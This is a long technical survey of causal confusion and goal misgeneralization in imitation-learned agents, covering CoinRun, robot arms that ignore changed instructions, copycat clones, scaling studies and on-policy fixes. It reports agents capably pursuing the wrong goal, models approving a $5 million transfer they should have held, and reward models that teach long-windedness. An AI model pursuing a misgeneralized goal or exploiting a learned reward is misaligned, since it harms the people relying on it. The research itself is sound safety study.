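The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as skillfully as before. To see whether the agent was heading for the wall, they also tried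 levels in which the character could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent still touches many of the moved coins, because they often lie in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with rewards for its own actions (reinforcement learning) rather than by imitation, so no informed demonstrator misled it. It still went wrong for much the same reason as the car that relied on its brake light. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The experiment shows that an agent can stay skilled while confused about its goal, but it doesn't show that this happens to agents trained by imitation.

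A later experiment, which used no reinforcement learning, comes closer to imitation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user had answered. It asked because the computer in its examples always had, which is a harmless form of Gao's effect.

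In a more worrying case, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had learned, by imitating demonstrations, to control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction (*Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*). In simulation, they told the arm to fetch one of two identical bowls, then changed the instruction to the other bowl. When the change came at the very start, the arm fetched the newly requested bowl in 80 of 80 trials. When it came 15 steps later, before the arm had touched anything, the arm did so in only 2 of 80. After a late change, one of the models completed the original task 72% of the time and stalled in most of the other trials.

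This is causal misidentification. The instruction caused the demonstrator's movements, but once an arm is on its way to a bowl, its position also shows which bowl it is going to. Li and colleagues proved that, from that point on, a model that ignores the instruction has exactly the same training loss as one that follows it. Adding demonstrations can change this only if the instruction changes partway through some of them, which doesn't happen in ordinary recordings. A developer who tests the robot with one instruction at a time will see it follow each one correctly.

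Imitation doesn't always preserve skill in this way. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested models of the same type on 50 simulated tasks and found that, in unfamiliar scenes, they often seemed to have the right intention but fumbled the movements. Optimists expect this kind of failure. A developer can't predict which kind of failure will occur just from knowing that a model learned by imitation, because that also depends on which cues appeared together in the demonstrations.

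### An accident or a plan

Optimists can reply that opening the wrong box is an accident. The clone guesses wrong and the frog jumps out, but the clone doesn't then try to release more frogs or stop anyone from shutting the box. A catastrophe would take a long series of well-chosen actions, not just a bad guess. Langosco and colleagues similarly write that when an agent's abilities fail, the only risks are "accidents due to incompetence", whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

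An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the difference. Their agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and kept collecting penalties, scoring worse than if it had done nothing or moved at random.

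So the optimists can answer Gao's argument if the question is whether a clone could carry out a takeover. But their reply doesn't limit how bad an accident can be, which depends on what people have connected the agent to. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three models ordered a $5 million bank transfer that they should have held back, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

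A bad guess can also affect more than one action. If the hidden fact is who is speaking or what they are trying to do, the guess can shape everything that follows, as it did when the model introduced itself as Alice. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect in language models that developers have trained further on a narrow set of bad examples. Unlike scattered mistakes, the resulting changes in behavior are coherent and lasting, and they carry over to other tasks. However, these models did not acquire their bad character by guessing at a missing fact, and having a lasting bad character is not the same as having a plan.

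The reply is weakest against goal misgeneralization. The robot arm that fetches the wrong bowl carries out a sequence of well-chosen movements, though the sequence is short and people had demonstrated it many times. The online essay *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come from planning, so a model that imitates them well enough should develop something like a planning process of its own. Such a clone could make plans that nobody had demonstrated, and might direct them at the wrong goal. But this is a prediction about very good imitators, and a planner that mistakes its own guesses for facts would still run into the difficulties that optimists describe.

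## How much competence the confusion costs, and whether scale restores it

The argument that confounded imitation makes agents safer depends on the confusion greatly reducing a clone's competence, even as developers add data and build bigger models. In published experiments, the loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the demonstrator's skill. Scale seems to reduce the loss when the recordings show what the demonstrator was responding to and include moments when following the misleading cue would be wrong. Otherwise, more of the same data helps less and can even make the clone worse.

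### Better predictions, worse driving

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues measured how much performance clones lose to the confusion by giving them the demonstrator's previous action. They used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the first two tasks, they added the previous action to the model's numerical inputs. In the games, they printed it as a small digit on the screen. The comparison models had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but they received random noise in place of the previous action in the first two tasks and saw the ordinary screen in the games.

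All the imitation models predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they played, the models without access to the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The models with access to it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the model whose screen displayed the previous action as a digit predicted actions better than the model without it, but played worse.

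An imitator can easily come to rely on the demonstrator's previous action because it is so informative about the current one. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the current action (one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss). The two variables the demonstrator actually responded to carried 0.71 and 0.38 bits.

The confusion can also occur without a digit printed on the screen. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two models to imitate driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One model received an overhead image of the road, and the other also received its own car's recent positions.

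| | Without position history | With position history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The model with the history had lower perplexity, which means it predicted better, but it drove little more than half as far as the model without it. All three measures of driving were worse with the history, although the collision counts varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with the history, 3.38 ± 2.55 without).

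### Copying the last action

A car's recent positions reveal what its driver has just been doing, much as the brake light does. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a clone that uses this to repeat the previous action. If a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light for 100 frames and then accelerating for 100 frames, a model that always predicts the previous action will be right 198 times out of 199. But if that model controls the car, it will stay at the light forever, because its own previous action was always to brake.

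Wen and colleagues looked for this habit by cloning demonstrators in six simulated robot tasks, giving each clone the current and previous observations. They trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. Its errors were between 3 and 38 times smaller for the clones than for the demonstrators, so the clones were far more repetitive. More repetitive clones tended to lose more reward. One simulated walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

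Seeing the previous observation helped in five of the six tasks, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The clones still fell well short of their demonstrators, earning about 75% of the demonstrator's reward with a four-legged "ant" and 61% with the cheetah, but only 24% with the walker, 16% with the hopper and 11% with a humanoid. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the demonstrators also had information that the clones lacked.

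Wen and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance using the same demonstrations, by penalizing the clone for retaining information about the previous action beyond what it needed to predict the next one. The walker's reward more than doubled and the hopper's more than tripled, although the humanoid barely improved. One version of the method produced a hopper with more than ten times the ordinary clone's prediction error but more than twice its reward, so a developer choosing between the two by prediction error would have picked the worse one.

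The problem persists in recent work on real robots. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested four tasks that require memory, such as searching a set of drawers for a key. Giving the robot a record of its past observations helped in two tasks and hurt in the other two, and average success fell from 14.4% to 12.8%. In one task, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with nothing in its gripper.

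Mark and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations' limited coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of them, and the robot soon produces one that no demonstrator did. In a simulated password-entry task, they trained the model to count the buttons it had pressed. It got better at this on new demonstrations, but on its own attempts its counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%.

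Other changes did help, without requiring the robot to learn from its own mistakes. Training the model to predict longer stretches of action made it rely less on misleading patterns. Showing it only a few key past moments, chosen by a separate vision-language model, raised average success on the real robots to 53.6%. In a mug-swapping task, extra demonstrations at first made the model with the full history worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the model that saw only key moments.

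### Thousands of hours of video games

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of scale in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They collected over 8,300 hours of gameplay by experienced players across more than 40 games, and trained models to imitate the players' keyboard and mouse actions. The models ranged from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

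These models receive their recent actions as well as the screen, so they can learn to copy those actions. Yue and colleagues kept the past actions because models given them play more like people, holding an action for several frames before switching. Copying was pronounced when they had little data, but it faded when they added more and gave the model a separate component for turning its decisions into key presses and mouse movements.

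To study the effect in isolation, they built a tiny version of the brake-light problem. A network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous frame, and three random numbers. It has to decide whether to brake. Its score is

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that brakes 90% of the time in the first situation and 10% of the time in the second scores log 9, or about 2.2. A network that follows the light gets a negative score, and a perfect driver's score is infinite. Every nonlinear network came close to the correct rule, and deeper networks did so sooner. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have been enough.

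The networks could learn the correct rule because it fits the data better. Relying on the light causes errors in only a few frames, but those errors always raise the training loss, so a network that trains for long enough can learn to stop relying on it.

Recordings don't always contain such frames. Ordinary demonstrations for Li and colleagues' robot arm have none from after the arm starts moving toward a bowl, so making the model larger doesn't teach it to follow a late change of instruction.

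### What the causality score measures

Nobody can write down the correct causes of every key press in a commercial game, so for the large models Yue and colleagues used a different measure. They took a sequence of images o and past actions a, replaced some of the images with images from another scene in the same game, and left the actions alone. If õ is the altered sequence and f is the model's prediction, then

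causality score = Σ D_KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) )

where the sum runs over many points in many sequences. A model that only copies its last action scores zero, because changing the images doesn't change its prediction. The score rose with model size and with the amount of data, except when data were scarce (about 30 million frames, out of roughly 500 million in the full set).

This is good evidence that larger models with more data rely less on their past actions alone, but weaker evidence that they have learned what causes what, because the score measures only how much a model relies on the image. The cloned driver that brakes when the dashboard light comes on could also score well, since the light is in the image. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) proposes a measure for robots that addresses this gap by tracking how sensitive a model is to parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task.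 Yue and colleagues also found that their score kept rising after a model had begun to overfit and was getting worse at predicting new recordings.

Playing performance is a more direct test of competence, and it improves less regularly with scale. In a hovercraft race, the four models took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap, in order of size. In a simple shooting game, they scored 24, 21, 28 and 37 more hits than they took. Each figure averages only three runs. The researchers also judged the models' play in four published games and preferred the largest model's overall. They didn't know which model they were watching, but they saw only the best of three attempts.

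People also watched a trained model play and took over when it got stuck, and Yue and colleagues added these corrections to the training data. The corrections made up less than 1% of the data, but they showed what to do in situations that skilled players seldom get into. Yue and colleagues do not separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of scale, so the result is not quite a test of pure imitation.

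Better prediction didn't always produce better play, either. Yue and colleagues first trained one model on about ten times as much gameplay video, using another model's guesses about which keys the players had pressed. This substantially lowered its error on held-out recordings, but the judges did not clearly prefer its play. In a Quake maze where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, the models consistently failed to press all three. Missing a button leaves the player stuck, but it is only a tiny departure from the recordings. The models succeeded much more often when given the instruction "press the red button".

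### When the clone sees less than the demonstrator

In every causality test by Yue and colleagues, the model could see the cause it was supposed to use, so the tests provide little evidence about cases like the box game, where the record omits what the expert knew. The closest evidence on missing information comes from *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), in which Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues trained clones of many sizes on eight Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack.

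In Atari, the clone and the demonstrator see the same screen, which shows nearly everything that matters. With enough computing power, the clones matched the demonstrator's score in seven of the eight games.

NetHack is harder because a player has to remember events from thousands of steps earlier. The demonstrator was AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules and keeps extensive records of what has happened. The best clone learned from 55 billion recorded steps and scored 7,784 points, against 4,504 for the best earlier system trained only on recordings. The average score in the recordings was 17,274. Tuyls and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off well below the demonstrator's score, so they don't expect scale alone to close the gap.

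Tuyls and colleagues suspect that missing information explains part of the gap, but they did not measure how much. The clones predicted better when they could look back over as many as 4,096 steps, and also when they could see the player's inventory, which AutoAscend relies on but earlier researchers had often left out. NetHack is a milder case than the box game, since a clone with a long enough memory and the right inputs could in principle see what AutoAscend saw.

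Tuyls and colleagues found that clones with lower prediction error also scored higher in every game, whereas in de Haan and colleagues' Pong result the better predictor played worse. These findings need not conflict, because Tuyls and colleagues compared larger and smaller models that saw the same things, while de Haan and colleagues compared models that saw different things. Prediction error can be a good guide to which of two similar clones plays better but still mislead about whether giving a clone another input will help.

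### A million robot recordings

Robot researchers have tried to avoid the confusion by pooling recordings from many laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes. In simulation, they told three of these models to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different part of the collection.

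Xing and colleagues blame the collection's structure. Each laboratory films a narrow range of tasks from a few camera positions, and the laboratories' recordings hardly overlap. The camera angle therefore indicates which laboratory made a recording, and so which task the robot is probably doing.

They make this precise for two equally large sets of recordings that don't overlap. Let u be something that should affect the robot's action, such as the position of an object, and v something that should not, such as the camera angle. Assume that u and v are independent within each set. The correlation between them in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

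Ī(u,v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the two sets, measured in bits. If each laboratory uses one object position and one camera angle, C is 0 and the correlation is 1, so the angle reveals the position exactly. If each uses four equally common positions and four equally common angles, each of those four distributions contributes 2 bits. C is then 8, and the correlation falls to 1/3.

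Variety within each set weakens the shortcut but never removes it, because the camera angle still identifies the laboratory. Overlap between the sets can remove it, as Xing and colleagues confirmed with a real robot arm. They trained a leading robot model, π0, on one task filmed from one viewpoint and a second task filmed from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model often did the wrong task and succeeded only 20% of the time. After they added recordings of a third task filmed from both viewpoints, the model stopped using the shortcut and succeeded 75% of the time on the swapped combinations.

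Adding variety carelessly made performance worse. In simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but giving each task its own viewpoint, reduced one model's success rate on new combinations of tasks and viewpoints to zero.

This is much like Kirk and Krueger's example of the two towns, where another million days of the same data would not correct the forecast. Here, though, well-chosen recordings were enough, because the record already contained the instruction that should determine the action. In a similar case, a bookshelf task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the robot had learned to associate the background color with which direction to pull a book, and it reached 84% success after the researchers rebalanced its demonstrations. In both cases, somebody had to identify the problem recordings. *What Matters, When?* (2026) still describes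 robustness to irrelevant visual details as an unsolved problem for large pretrained robot models, and *CofactVLA* (2026) describes familiar layouts and prominent objects that override a robot's instructions.

### Whether text can teach causes

Robot recordings rarely include the reasons for people's actions, but text often does. In the discussion of Kirk and Krueger's essay, one reader argued that a language model has to learn a great deal about causes to predict what people write. This includes particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides, and general principles, such as that correlation is not causation. A model that has learned these things might even make reasonable guesses about what will happen when a model like itself starts to act. The reader added that people also learn most of their science passively, from books rather than from their own controlled trials.

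In 2022, the essayist who doubted that models would reliably apply such knowledge distinguished doing well on a certain set of math problems from being able to do math. The essayist also thought that neural networks' mistakes were different in kind from people's. The reader replied that GPT-3 had done well on math problems without special training on them. Language models have since become far better at math, but their developers now also train them with rewards, so this progress is weak evidence about what imitation alone can teach.

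Another reader argued that scale should favor true causes because they summarize the data more compactly. If a model learned about shorts, ice cream and sunshine from millions of documents, a separate rule connecting shorts with ice cream would be redundant, because sunshine explains both. That is plausible where the text mentions the weather often enough, for the same reason that the toy network stopped relying on the brake light.

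Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether imitation can teach the more general skill of finding out what causes what. They built artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A clone learned only from recordings of the expert.

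D never influenced E in the training worlds, even indirectly, but in the test worlds the strongest influence on E always ran through D. The clone ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of several simpler rules, including rules based on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, it also learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, in combinations it had never seen.

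This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues' analysis of self-delusion, because the expert starts out as ignorant as the clone. It sets every variable in turn, whatever the hidden links are, so its choice of experiment a carries no information about them. For any result o,

P(o|a) = P(o|do(a))

and the clone can safely interpret its own experiments as it would the expert's. When the expert later acts on what it has learned, everything it knows is already in the record.

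Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, only two of these features mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could handle the new feature only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features.

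Explanations helped even when the recordings were ambiguous. In another experiment, the rewarded object always stood out in color, shape and texture at once, so the recordings couldn't show which feature mattered. Clones that had also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those trained on explanations about another feature chose by that feature. This supports the argument that text can supply causal knowledge that recordings of behavior lack. The benefit depends on the explanations being correct, because the clones followed whichever feature the explanations described.

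These worlds were tiny, and the demonstrations always included experiments. An expert who already knew the links would not have needed to experiment, so the clone would not have learned to, just as Gao's clone learns to ask too few questions. Language models have more to learn from, because scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe what people tried when they didn't know the answer, and what happened. Lampinen and colleagues still regard confounding as a serious problem for passive learners, and expect models with some active training to develop more reliable causal strategies.

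## Whether later interaction removes the confusion

A clone trained on the expert's rounds of the box game has never seen a frog. If it plays a hundred rounds of its own, with someone hiding the prize afresh each time, it will find the prize in about fifty. Developers can then retrain it on those rounds, without telling it where the prize was, and it will learn that a box it opens contains the prize half the time.

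This is on-policy training, which is further training on situations that the model's own actions produced. It is the biggest problem for the optimists' argument because it removes self-delusion fairly easily wherever the agent sees the real results of its actions. It is less effective against other kinds of confusion, and an agent with accurate expectations may still be bad at its task.

### Why acting breaks the confounding

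Let h be the fact the expert knew, a the action and o the outcome. A model trained on the expert's records learns

P(o|a) = Σ P(o|a,h)·P(h|a)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. The factor P(h|a) causes the trouble, because the expert's choice depended on h. The clone chooses without knowing h, so in the data it produces, P(h|a) is just P(h), and

P(o|a) = Σ P(o|a,h)·P(h) = P(o|do(a))

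In the box game, the first sum is 1 and the second is ½. Douglas and colleagues point out that a model retrained on its own data learns the second sum by ordinary prediction, so developers don't have to build in any causal reasoning.

To remove the confusion, later interaction has to supply real outcomes, and the hidden fact has to vary independently of what the agent does. Ortega and colleagues imagine a language model that writes a lot of text, which then ends up in a training corpus. Relearning from that text only confirms the model's delusions. The fast-food assistant could train on a thousand transcripts of itself announcing cheeseburgers without learning what is on the menu. To learn that, it needs replies from customers who can read the menu board.

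Mixing old and new data corrects only part of the error. If the expert played half the rounds and the clone played the other half, and the data doesn't include who was playing, the model will assign the prize a probability of 75%. If the data did include this, the model could learn the probability for each player.

### Asking the expert again

An older fix, DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, brings the expert back. The clone acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the clone reached, and the developers add those answers to the training data. The car that relies on its brake light would, with the light off, roll toward a pedestrian, and the expert would answer that it should brake. After enough such answers, following the light no longer fits the data.

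DAgger can require many answers from the expert. In the simulated tasks where de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the clone's inputs, it needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Sometimes there is no safe way to get these answers, because it would mean putting a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained car gets into.

DAgger was designed to deal with distribution shift. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar procedure for hidden facts, which they call counterfactual teaching. During training, the expert knows the hidden fact and the agent doesn't. At each step, the agent predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals its choice, and the training loss depends on the probability the agent gave to that choice, whatever the agent did. The interaction continues from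 the agent's action.

The paper's example of five slot machines shows why this helps. In recordings, an expert who has just played machine 3 and lost plays it again 27% of the time, because the expert probably had a good reason to choose it. An agent that has just lost on machine 3 chose it by guessing. Averaged over many games, the expert will recommend machine 3 to that agent only 14% of the time, down from 20% before the first play. Cloning teaches the agent to play machine 3 again 27% of the time, while counterfactual teaching gives 14%, which is correct for an agent that guessed.

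Recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose the clone opens box 1 during training, but the recording shows the expert opening box 2. The recording doesn't show what the clone would have found. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 1 in that round. The expert always opens the box with the prize, so none of the recordings show the frog. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem, and think any solution will need assumptions about the hidden fact.

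### Slow clues and unreliable teachers

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) proved that an on-policy learner's average performance over a long run can match that of an expert who knows a fact hidden from the learner. This requires that the learner's observations eventually reveal the fact and that its early mistakes be recoverable. They found no comparable guarantee for cloning.

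The test used a variant of the slot-machine game with five machines, one of them correct. The expert played the correct machine 80% of the time, and the feedback on whether a play was correct was wrong 30% of the time. The clone picked a machine at random and kept playing it. After 2,000 plays it was still right only one time in five, while the on-policy agent had reached the expert's level. The two agents followed the same rule, except that the clone counted its own plays as evidence of which machine was correct. Each play multiplied the clone's odds on that machine, relative to any other, by 16 (0.8 against 0.05), while feedback that the play was wrong divided them by only 7/3 (0.7 against 0.3).

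In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, Swamy and colleagues found that a clone did worse when it was shown its recent history, while a learner trained with DAgger did not get sharply worse. They doubt that remedies without interaction, such as Wen and colleagues' penalty on remembering past actions, will transfer reliably to real problems. But the robots improved when they saw only a few key past moments, which suggests that such remedies can still be useful even if they aren't guaranteed to work.

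The guarantee for on-policy learners also leaves out a lot, because it covers only a long-run average, which early mistakes don't affect. Disregarding those mistakes is reasonable for slot machines, but not for an agent choosing between a door with gold behind it and a door with a tiger, where one mistake could be fatal.

Teachers also make mistakes, which is a separate reason to train on the learner's own situations. Foster and colleagues had proved that cloning a reliable expert can work as well as querying one. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert who follows a faulty policy a fraction η of the time. To match the same expert without the faults, a clone can need a number of recordings that grows in proportion to

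(1 − η)^−(H+2)

where H is the number of steps in the task. With η at 5%, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and more than 30,000 for 200. A learner that can ask about the situations it reaches needs a number of rounds that grows at most with the square of H.

The experiments used on-policy distillation, in which a student language model generates text and a teacher model provides the training signal on that text. With a noisy teacher, the standard versions learned nothing about adding 31 numbers, even after more than a million interactions. A variant in which the student always gave its most probable answer during training, instead of sampling one, reached perfect accuracy. So interaction doesn't automatically repair a model. These results concern a teacher's errors, not facts hidden from the student, so they are only indirect evidence about confounding.

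### Finding the true cause by trial

When the agent can observe a misleading cue, it can find the true cause by experiment. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to imitate the expert while hiding a random selection of its inputs and indicating which ones were hidden. This produces a separate clone for each combination of inputs. The cloned driver with two inputs, the pedestrian and the brake light, would have four versions. Testing them, preferably in a simulator, would show that the version that sees only the pedestrian drives best.

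With 30 inputs there are about a billion versions, too many to try. De Haan and colleagues ran a modest number of them, recorded each run's total reward, and used regression to estimate how much each input helped or hurt.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" ran versions of a cloned policy that relied on different possible causes of the expert's actions, and used the rewards they earned to choose among them. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. In Pong and UpNDown, it restored the reward to that of a comparable clone that had never seen the misleading digit, which showed the previous action. In Enduro, it helped considerably. The paper also tested asking the expert about situations where the versions disagreed most. That worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games, according to the paper because agreement with an expert is an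 imperfect guide to reward.

The method needs inputs that separate causes from misleading cues, and Kirk and Krueger doubt that developers could meet this requirement in general. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each mixed several quantities, the reward after trial runs fell from −137 to −145. Selecting among inputs also cannot reveal a fact that none of them contains.

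### Retraining on the agent's own wins

Douglas and colleagues studied a repair that needs neither an expert nor a list of candidate causes. The model plays, the developers keep the games it won, and they retrain it to play as it did in those games. If π₀ is the original player, then each round of retraining gives

πₖ(a|s) = P(a|s, R=1), with the probability taken over games played by πₖ₋₁

They proved that πₖ converges to a best possible player as k grows, provided that:

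- The game has finitely many situations, actions and steps, and always starts from the same situation.
- The player can see the full situation.
- The only reward is a win or a loss at the end, and it depends only on the last situation and action.
- The original player has some chance of taking every action in every situation.

The proof is easiest to follow for a game with one move. Keeping only the wins multiplies each action's probability by its chance of winning, up to a common factor. After k rounds,

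πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a)·P(R=1|a)ᵏ

so the action with the best chance outgrows the others. In longer games, the later moves improve independently of the first one, and once they are good the first move improves too.

In the three-card game, the model set to "won" wins twice as often when it opens with a diamond as when it opens with a heart, so each further round of retraining doubles the odds that it opens with a diamond.

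| Further rounds of retraining | Chance of opening with a diamond | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 90% |
| 4 | 8/9 | 94% |

One more round of retraining makes up for each card added to the game, so the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. This weakens the argument that imitation prevents agents from carrying out long plans.

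The last assumption may fail, because random players draw forty diamonds in a row only about once in a trillion games. If the records contain no such game, a model that copies them exactly gives a winning diamond opening zero probability, and doubling that probability leaves it at zero.

Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, set it to win, and had it play against random moves. They then retrained it twice on its own games. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.7125 to 0.8225 and then to 0.8325. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.615 to 0.6775 and then to 0.6825, although it had moved first in all the retraining games. Their measure of incoherence fell after the first retraining but rose after the second. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes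 in the limit.

### Accurate expectations without much more skill

Douglas and colleagues also built a game to measure self-delusion. A padlock has 15 switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the other five are random. The experts in the records know the whole code, so they set each switch correctly the first time. A clone can learn the ten fixed digits but has to guess the rest. It then treats its guesses as if an expert had made them, so it predicts that the lock will open.

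The researchers retrained the clone on its own games, with the failures labeled as failures. For comparison, they trained another model only on random play.

| Training | Delusion measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure compares the model's predictions about the lock with the true probabilities. A model that was certain of something that had a one-in-four chance of being true would score log 4, or 1.386. Retraining removed most of the false certainty but added less than one percentage point of accuracy. A better player would search the 32 possible settings of the last five switches, but the retrained model apparently learned little about how to do so.

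Nearly all the skill the model had came from imitation, as the result for random play shows. This counts against the reading optimists could give here, that competence is harder to repair than expectations. Douglas and colleagues see this as an advantage of training in two stages. The model first learns the structure of a task, which takes a lot of data, from plentiful recordings, and then needs little further training to lose its delusion.

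### Actions the agent never tries

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) proved in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that a clone trained on too few demonstrations can be impossible to correct through later interaction. If the clone never saw the demonstrator take a certain action in some situation, it never takes that action there, so it never discovers that the action works. In the cases they constructed, no amount of the clone's own experience would reveal the best behavior.

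Their remedy makes the clone less sure of itself where it has seen little. Suppose a situation appears n times in the demonstrations, the demonstrator took action a in nₐ of them, and A actions are available. An ordinary clone takes action a with probability nₐ/n. The alternative is

(nₐ + 1) / (n + A)

When there are two possible actions and all three demonstrations show the same one, the ordinary clone never tries the other action, while the alternative clone tries it a fifth of the time. After 300 such demonstrations, the alternative clone tries it once in 302 times. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a little of the alternative clone's behavior into the ordinary clone's. For robots, they approximate the alternative clone's behavior by adding noise to the demonstrated movements.

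Practice improved both the ordinary and the modified clones, but it improved the modified ones more. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, they started with similar success rates, 22.2% and 23.5%. After the robots had used 2,000 practice runs to learn which of their own proposed actions were best, the ordinary clones succeeded 36.3% of the time and the modified clones 63.4%. On a real robot arm, 100 practice runs raised the ordinary clone's success at picking up a banana from 2 of 20 attempts to 10, and the modified clone's from 4 to 16.

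This remedy covers only actions the expert might have taken, and the clone sometimes needs to take others. In the costly version of the box game, the clone ought to look inside a box before choosing, but the expert never did. After a million recorded rounds without a look, the formula gives looking a probability of about one in a million.

So retraining could correct the clone's delusion without making its behavior less harmful. It would correctly put the chance of a frog at one half, but keep opening boxes at random and still average −4.5. To do better, it would need to use its forecasts when choosing actions, which would at least lead it to leave the boxes shut or try an action nobody had demonstrated.

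### Correlations that survive interaction

Acting breaks the link between a hidden fact and the agent's own choices, but other correlations remain unless the agent or its developers disturb them. The agent in CoinRun learned entirely from its own actions and still ran past the coin when it was moved, because during training the coin had always been at the end of the level.

In the discussion of Kirk and Krueger's essay, a reader asked why a confused model wouldn't fail at first, learn from its failures, and stop being confused. One of the two authors replied that if developers kept the same prediction objective and just updated the data, continued training might only teach the model the new misleading correlations. For example, if an ice-cream seller moved from the sunny town to the gloomy one and retrained a sales model this way, the model would learn the gloomy town's lower figure but would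 still be wrong about the effect of handing out shorts. The same author was more hopeful about continual online training where the model will be used, but left open whether that would be enough.

Reinforcement learning can also introduce confusion through the reward. Developers often can't write a formula for what they want, so they ask people to compare pairs of outputs, train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and then train the agent to score well with that model. But the reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons. If people prefer thorough answers, and those also tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length, and training against it will teach the agent to be long-winded.

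Tien and colleagues (2022) examined this problem for simulated robots in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Robots trained to maximize the learned rewards behaved badly, and Tien and colleagues took this as evidence that the reward models were causally confused. Kirk and Krueger advise against extending this result to other settings, because they think it may only show that a reward model trained from scratch on few comparisons generalizes poorly to unfamiliar behavior. Still, an agent in training is supposed to find behavior that the comparisons didn't include, so the reward model will almost certainly have to score some unfamiliar behavior.

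### A possible leap in competence

If interaction does remove the confusion, it might do so abruptly. Kirk and Krueger warn that a model that suddenly stops being confused during further training could become much more competent and general, because it could now perform well in many more situations. Capability forecasts based on the confused model would then be too low. They also allow that further training may not fix the problem at all.

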